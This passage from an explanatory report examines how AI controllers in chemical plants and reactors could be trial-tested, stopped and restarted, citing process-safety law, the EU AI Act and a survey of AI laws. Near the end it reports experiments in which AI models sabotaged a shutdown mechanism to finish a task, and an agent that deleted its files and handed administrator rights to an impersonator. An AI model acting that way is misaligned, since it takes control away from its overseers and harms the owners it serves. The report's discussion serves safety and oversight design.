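For large n, this gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true failure probability were higher than 3/n, fewer than one trial in twenty would finish without a failure. For events that occur randomly over time, the same reasoning gives an upper bound of 3/T on their rate, where T is the length of the trial.

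| Evidence without a single failure | 95 percent upper bound |
|---|---|
| 35 days of control | 31 failures a year |
| One year of control | 3 failures a year |
| 30 years of control, added up over several plants | One failure in 10 years |
| 30 handovers | 1 in 10 handovers fails |
| 300 handovers | 1 in 100 fails |
| 3,000 handovers | 1 in 1,000 fails |

Dividing the trial into smaller units doesn't lower the bound on failures per year. If the AI adjusts the valves once a minute, it makes 50,400 decisions in 35 days, and the bound falls to 0.006 percent per decision. But it makes 525,600 decisions a year, so the yearly bound is still 31 failures.

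The figure of 31 failures a year is an upper bound, and nobody has reason to think that the AI at JSR would have failed that often. The companies had other grounds for confidence, including the simulator, the check against old records and the operators watching. Confidence about rare failures has to come almost entirely from these, because the 35-day trial provides so little evidence about such failures.

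The trial was also too short to reveal much about trips. In the earlier example, an AI raised the rate of dangerous deviations from one every ten years to one a year. Even at the higher rate, the chance of having no dangerous deviation would be 91 percent in a 35-day trial and 37 percent in a full year.

Longer trials help, but proving that the AI is as good as the old controller takes a long time. The table suggests that 30 plant-years without a deviation are needed to show a rate below one in ten years. An AI that exactly matched the old controller's rate of one in ten years would be expected to have three deviations in that time, and would have only a 5 percent chance of passing. An AI that was ten times better would have about a 74 percent chance.

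Adding up experience from several plants also assumes that the plants fail independently. Grosvenor and colleagues point to operating experience with digital controls in nuclear plants, where the main concern about common-cause failure is a software fault shared by every identical copy. Engineers may therefore learn much less from 30 plants running the same AI for a year than from 30 separate tests.

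### What should a trial measure instead?

Engineers can learn more by causing handovers on purpose. At Yonggwang in South Korea, engineers tested the reactor power cutback system by stopping a feedwater pump at full power. An AI trial could do something similar on a smaller scale by switching the AI off once per shift and letting the fallback take over. With three shifts a day, a 35-day trial would include 105 handovers. If all succeeded, the upper bound on the probability of failure per handover would be about 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

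The handovers would have to cover different conditions to be worth that much. For the example tank, the AI could stop early in the feed, late in the feed or during a disturbance in the water supply. Sometimes it should crash, and sometimes it should keep sending believable but wrong commands, so that the monitor has to detect the problem by itself. Engineers would record how far the temperature rose, how long it took to settle, whether the protection system had to act and how long normal production took to resume.

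They would also have to count spurious handovers, when the fallback takes over without good reason. Two in 35 days would be about 21 a year, but with so few events the true rate could plausibly be from about 3 to 75. Operators might hardly notice 3 a year, but at 75 they would face more than one a week and might start bypassing the monitor.

Smaller warning signs occur more often than trips, so data on them accumulates faster. A tank with one high-temperature alarm a week has about 52 a year, enough to make a doubling obvious. But fewer alarms don't guarantee fewer accidents. An AI could prevent most small temperature swings and still allow an occasional large one by letting unreacted material accumulate. The trial should also track how close the tank comes to the edge of the recoverable set.

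Some faults are too dangerous to create in a working plant, such as losing all cooling with 60 percent of the batch unreacted. Engineers can simulate these faults instead, and 3,000 handovers without a failure would lower the upper bound on the failure rate to 1 in 1,000 for the simulated tank. But a single wrong assumption about the reaction would affect all 3,000 runs. Engineers would still need to compare the simulation with handovers on the real tank, starting with little unreacted material and full cooling.

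## Who may stop an AI-run plant, and who may restart it?

During a trial, the engineers present can agree on when to switch the AI off, but in a plant that runs for years, the decision may fall to a night-shift operator, a manager, a regulator or a software supplier, who see different evidence and may disagree. Machines, employees and public bodies each already have some power to stop a plant, and an AI controller has to fit into that arrangement.

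### Who can stop a plant today?

The protection system can shut down the plant without further approval, because managers authorized this when they approved the trip limits. When a danger develops more slowly, people have time to decide whether to shut down. In the US, two federal rules cover many plants that hold large amounts of hazardous chemicals. OSHA's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (2002) protects workers, and eCFR's *Operating procedures*, a section of the Environmental Protection Agency's accident rule, protects people outside the plant. Both require companies to write down when an emergency shutdown is necessary and to make qualified operators responsible for it.

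Other employees have a weaker right under federal law. The Supreme Court confirmed in 1980 that they may refuse work they reasonably believe would kill or seriously injure them, but the unit keeps running after they walk away. California went further for oil refineries after a leaking pipe at Chevron's Richmond refinery ruptured and caught fire in 2012.

| | Federal rules | California's refinery rule |
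|---|---|---|
| Who may order an emergency shutdown | Qualified operators | The qualified operator in charge of the unit |
| What other employees may do | Refuse dangerous work | Recommend a partial or complete shutdown |
| When a restart needs a formal safety review | For new plants and significant changes | Also after partial or unplanned shutdowns and major maintenance |

The California Department of Industrial Relations' text also limits how long people can tolerate a leak. The employer has to isolate the equipment, shut down and depressurise, or define conditions for handling the leak that are at least as safe, so continuing to run needs a justification. The rule covers only refineries, so it wouldn't apply to the example tank. It may also change. The department's *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries* lists amendments proposed in November 2025, after a settlement ended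 two lawsuits by an oil industry association, but they had no effective date as of July 2026.

The authority to stop a plant is of little use if nobody understands the warning. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, high-pressure alarms sounded at 2:51 a.m. Staff blamed a familiar problem with condensate in the vent pipes, but the cause was liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical. Its release killed four workers.

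Public bodies can also stop a plant. A US workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger can't close the plant directly. The Secretary of Labor has to ask a federal court for an order, which must allow a safe and orderly shutdown. The Environmental Protection Agency can issue its own order, lasting up to 60 days, when there is no time to sue. In the EU, national authorities must prohibit a plant from operating if its safety measures are seriously deficient. All these powers are too slow to stop a runaway reaction, but they can keep an unsafe plant from restarting.

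US reactors have stricter rules. Only licensed operators may handle the controls, and any other device that can change the reactor's power may operate only with the knowledge and consent of a licensed operator at the controls. An AI that moved control rods would have to meet those conditions, unless the NRC changed them or granted an exemption.

### Seven of forty

Perez argues that for a stop button to work, someone also has to settle who may use it, what evidence justifies using it and whose knowledge counts. Process plants settle much of this in advance through trip limits, written procedures and operator training, but in his view laws on AI rarely do.

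One survey looked for binding stopping requirements in forty instruments whose main purpose is to govern AI, including national laws, international agreements, technical standards and company policies. An instrument counted if it gives a public authority the power to order a halt, obliges a company to carry one out, or requires the ability to halt to be built in. Seven qualified: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese measures, two Korean laws and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence.

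Thirteen of the forty are very similar US state laws on companion chatbots. Counting them as one makes the proportion seven of 28. Another twelve are international agreements, standards and company policies, most of which aren't legally binding. The survey also leaves out laws on older activities that now use AI, such as process-safety rules, which apply to a plant whether a person, a conventional controller or an AI sets its valves. The survey is good evidence that AI law contains little about stopping, but it doesn't show that nobody could legally stop an AI-run plant.

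The seven laws are few and, more worryingly, only three of them provide for stopping a system in operation: the EU Act, one of the Korean laws and the Vietnamese law. The other four suspend a service or end a licence. California's, for example, gives a provider 96 hours to revoke the licence of a customer who has disabled the labelling of AI-generated content.

Perez finds three gaps that would matter in a plant:

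- **Sequence.** None of the forty instruments specifies the order in which people should carry out a stop.
- **Evidence.** The company that sells or uses the AI usually judges whether the danger is great enough. Korea's law is an exception, because any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people.
- **Resumption.** No instrument specifies who may authorise a return to service, or on what evidence.

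He also had two language models classify 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm, and nothing had stopped the AI in about 80 percent of them. That figure probably overstates how often harmful AI goes unstopped, because a database of harms leaves out cases in which someone stopped the system in time. Among incidents where a stop was possible but absent, those involving physical harm mostly lacked a technical means of stopping the AI, while those involving informational or economic harm mostly lacked someone with clear authority to stop it.

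### Does an AI stop like a plant?

The comparison works best for an AI on the plant's own computers, because one company owns the controller, the valves and the fallback. It works less well for an agent, a program that gets instructions from a large model and carries them out. For example, an agent on rented servers might send setpoints to the example tank. Perez lists six places where someone can interrupt an agent system.

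| Where someone interrupts the AI | Who usually can | What may carry on |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Its developer | Setpoints already sent |
| The agent's link to the plant | The plant | The agent, which may try another route |
| The server that runs the agent | The plant or a cloud company | A copy that someone starts elsewhere |
| The servers that run the model | The model's developer | The agent, with commands already issued |
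| The processors | A chip maker or regulator, in principle | Setpoints already sent |
| The power supply | A utility or data centre | Setpoints already sent, perhaps without logs to explain them |

None of the interruptions on this list changes the tank's temperature. The plant therefore needs its own stop at the link, which it controls and can back up with a conventional controller. The order matters, as it does in a chemical shutdown. The conventional controller first takes over with its default setpoints, then the link closes, and operators cancel any commands still waiting. They then save the logs and shut the agent down.

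Engineers can calculate the temperature at which a mixture becomes dangerous, but they have no similar limit for a model's judgement. A chemical reaction also can't work around the people trying to stop it, whereas some AI models have sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish their task. In one set of experiments that Perez describes, with more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, some did this in up to 97 percent of runs. Those situations were artificial, and the rate was about 16 percent in a benchmark built from ordinary ones. None of these tests involved a plant.

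AI agents can also obey too easily. One shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. A plant can let anyone press an emergency button because people have to pass the gate to reach it. But a stop command sent over a network needs proof of who sent it, and something other than the AI should check that proof.

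Scale is another difference. If a regulator ordered one AI model out of service, every plant that relied on it would lose it on the same day. A grid can usually cover the loss of one reactor but might not cover the loss of ten.

### A halt "in a safe state"

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, usually the companies that develop them, to let a human overseer interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure, so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state." The system here is the AI, and the Act doesn't define "safe state." A supplier could argue that software meets the requirement if it finishes its calculation and stops sending commands, even if the tank is heating up. IEC 61511 defines the safe state as a state of the process, and a plant can write that definition into its contract with the supplier.

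A careful shutdown can still leave equipment in a dangerous condition, as a railway accident in Quebec showed. In July 2013, a locomotive caught fire on an oil train parked above Lac-Mégantic. Firefighters shut off the locomotive's fuel and electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. No engine was then supplying air to the brakes, and too few hand brakes were on to hold the train. It rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people.

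The Act also requires a company using a high-risk AI to suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a risk even when used as instructed. The provider writes those instructions, and the company using the AI may have no independent way to discover the risk. Public authorities cannot stop the system directly. They can order a recall, which includes disabling the system, but a company may have up to 15 working days to comply.

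The Act doesn't make clear whether a plant controller counts as high-risk. It covers AI that serves as a safety component of certain products, such as pressure equipment, if the product needs an outside assessment before sale. It also covers safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. That list doesn't include chemical production, so an AI running the example tank would probably be covered only as a safety component of the equipment. An AI running a reactor that supplies electricity is more likely to fall under the list. But recital 55, which explains the provision, describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect it and aren't necessary for it to function. An AI that detects fires would fit that description more easily than one that runs the reactor.

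The high-risk duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review (2026), a law that entered into force in July moved them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as electricity supply, and to 2 August 2028 for products such as pressure equipment.

If a plant's owner substantially modifies a high-risk AI system, the EU AI Act treats the owner as the system's new provider, even though the original developer may still run the model. The duty to supply a working way to stop the system can then pass from the developer to an owner who is less able to supply it.

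### What do safety authorities expect of AI?

In 2024 the NRC published an assessment of where its rules don't fit AI. Grosvenor and colleagues report that, in the assessment, the NRC expects physics-based models to be used in roles that matter for safety. The weaknesses it lists in learned models include the limits of training data, opaque reasoning, and the lack of an independent way to know the right answer during a test. Grosvenor and colleagues add that Part 57, the microreactor rule the NRC proposed in 2026, anticipates autonomous operation. Their company wants to sell a system in which a physics model decides, so they have a reason to stress the NRC's expectation about such models. Neither the assessment nor the proposed rule permits anyone to run a reactor with AI.

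In 2025, CISA and its partner agencies issued non-binding guidance for AI in industrial control. One of its four principles is to build oversight and failsafe practices into the AI and the equipment it controls. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026), a proposal for AI in critical infrastructure, would similarly allow more autonomy only where people can monitor the AI, interrupt it and take back control in time. For high-consequence decisions, a human would have to take over before the AI acts. That could work for a new feed recipe, which can wait an hour, but a runaway reaction leaves too little time for a human to take over.

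Functional-safety standards for AI are at an early stage. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, sorts AI by how much it affects a safety function. Most AI controllers fit its category for AI that is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by placing more demands on it. A technical report contains no requirements, so a company can't be certified against it. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, also mention IEC 63187, a standard in development that takes a broader view of whole systems, but they note that it is not expected to deal fully with the risks of advanced general-purpose AI. For now, the firmest requirements are those that already apply to the protection system, whatever controller the plant uses.

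### When a plant can't run without its AI

The ability to stop an AI is useful only if people are willing to use it, and their willingness depends partly on what stopping costs. In the earlier example, an accident would cost 500 million dollars. Suppose switching the AI off would prevent it. If the plant can continue under a conventional controller, switching the AI off costs 50,000 dollars in lost efficiency, so operators should do it as soon as they see more than a 0.01 percent chance that the AI is causing a real hazard. If the plant can't run without the AI, switching it off means a full shutdown, which costs 5 million dollars, and the threshold rises to 1 percent. An operator who sees a 0.1 percent chance of a hazard should switch the AI off in the first plant but not in the second.

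A plant can end up in the second position without anyone choosing it. Suppose five crews take turns running the example plant in three shifts a day. Without an AI, each crew controls it by hand on about 219 shifts a year. If the AI takes over and the company schedules one shift a month without it, each crew gets about 2.4 shifts of practice a year. The company may also find that two people per shift are enough instead of four. When the AI fails, those two may be able to trip the plant but not keep it running, in which case they can't carry out the conventional step of the fallback chain, even though the plant's procedures still include it.

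None of the plant trials has measured how quickly operators lose these skills. Aviation suggests that a clear duty to stop isn't enough even for people whose skills are current. Pilots are supposed to break off a landing and go around if their approach is unstable, for example too fast or too high. According to research that Perez cites, they do so in only about 3 percent of unstable approaches.

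California's refinery rule gives employers some tools against this decline. They must analyse staffing levels, training and fatigue, and follow written procedures when they reorganise staff (Insurance Journal, 2017). Refresher training is due at least every three years, which is a long gap for a crew that has to take over from an AI within minutes. A plant would do better to schedule regular shifts without the AI and check that enough people are on duty to run them.

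A plant that relies on an AI hosted by another company can lose access to it for reasons unrelated to the plant. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic couldn't sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, reportedly with 90 minutes' notice. Global access to one of them, Fable 5, returned on 1 July. A plant that needed Fable 5 to operate would have stood idle for 19 days.

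Perez proposes requiring utilities, hospitals and banks to keep a minimum level of service going without AI, a duty he finds in no existing law. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, comes close in one respect, because it lists moving an operation to a backup system or an earlier version of the AI among the measures the government should consider requiring.

### Five questions before the AI returns

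Stopping an AI and stopping a plant are separate events, so restarting them should be separate too. If the conventional controller still works, the plant can resume production under it while people investigate the AI, which removes much of the pressure to switch the AI back on quickly. Restarting the plant still carries the usual hazards, and the AI raises additional questions.

| Question | Existing plant practice | For an AI controller |
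|---|---|---|
| Has someone found the cause? | California refineries start investigating a serious incident within 48 hours | Replay the recorded readings and commands, and find out whether the AI, a sensor or the process was at fault |
| Has someone checked the equipment? | Staff review it before hazardous material enters | Compare the real valve positions and levels with the AI's record of them |
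| Has the model or its data changed? | Changes need a technical reason and authorisation | Treat retraining, a new sensor or a supplier's update as a change |
| Does the fallback work? | Technicians test protective functions | Switch the AI off on purpose, under several conditions |
| Who is accountable? | Procedures set out who must authorise a change | Name one person who can refuse the restart |

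When a learned controller fails, the cause may be hard to find because the failure can't always be traced to one mistake. Aviation regulators faced a similar uncertainty with the Boeing 737 MAX, which they grounded in 2019 after two crashes. They required specified corrections before each aircraft could fly again, but they didn't require the accident investigations to be finished or set a return date in advance. Plant operators could likewise let the AI return before they understand every detail of the failure, but only under conditions in which it has passed new tests. The AI might first advise operators, then adjust setpoints within narrow bounds, and finally regain direct control.

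Fixing one failure is weak evidence that a system is safe from others. Fable 5 returned to service after Anthropic trained a filter to block the demonstrated way around its safeguards, but the fix didn't show how many other ways existed. If an AI overheated the tank after a delivery of strong feed, engineers should also test the corrected version with weak feed, a sticking valve and a drifting thermometer.

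California's rules on plant changes exempt a replacement with an identical part. The exemption shouldn't apply to a retrained model, which can behave differently from the old one even if its name and connections are the same. Small updates can also add up. Carlucci and colleagues note that reviewers of AI-written code at AI companies judge each change separately and can miss the combined effect. If every retraining shifts the AI's valve commands by up to 2 percent, ten approved updates could shift them by about 20 percent. Engineers should therefore compare each new version with both its immediate predecessor and the last version that went through the full set of tests.

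Under US law, a reactor must shut down if it exceeds a safety limit, which protects barriers such as the fuel cladding. The company must record the cause and the correction, and it may not resume operation until the NRC authorises it. Most trips happen well before a reactor reaches a safety limit, and the company decides when to restart. A plant could divide authority over its AI in a similar way. The shift supervisor could approve the AI's return to control after a harmless loss of connection, but someone outside the production team would have to approve it after a dangerous command.

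The person who approves the restart needs access to the logs and test results. Without them, naming that person mainly determines who will be blamed if the restart goes wrong. California requires someone who currently works in the unit to take part in the review before a refinery process restarts. An operator who has just run the plant without the AI would be a good choice. Someone must also be able to withdraw the approval. Carlucci and colleagues found that the published policies of AI companies named a role that could expand the use of an AI system but none that could reduce it. Companies may have such a role internally, but a plant should put it in writing so that the night shift knows who can take the AI out of service.
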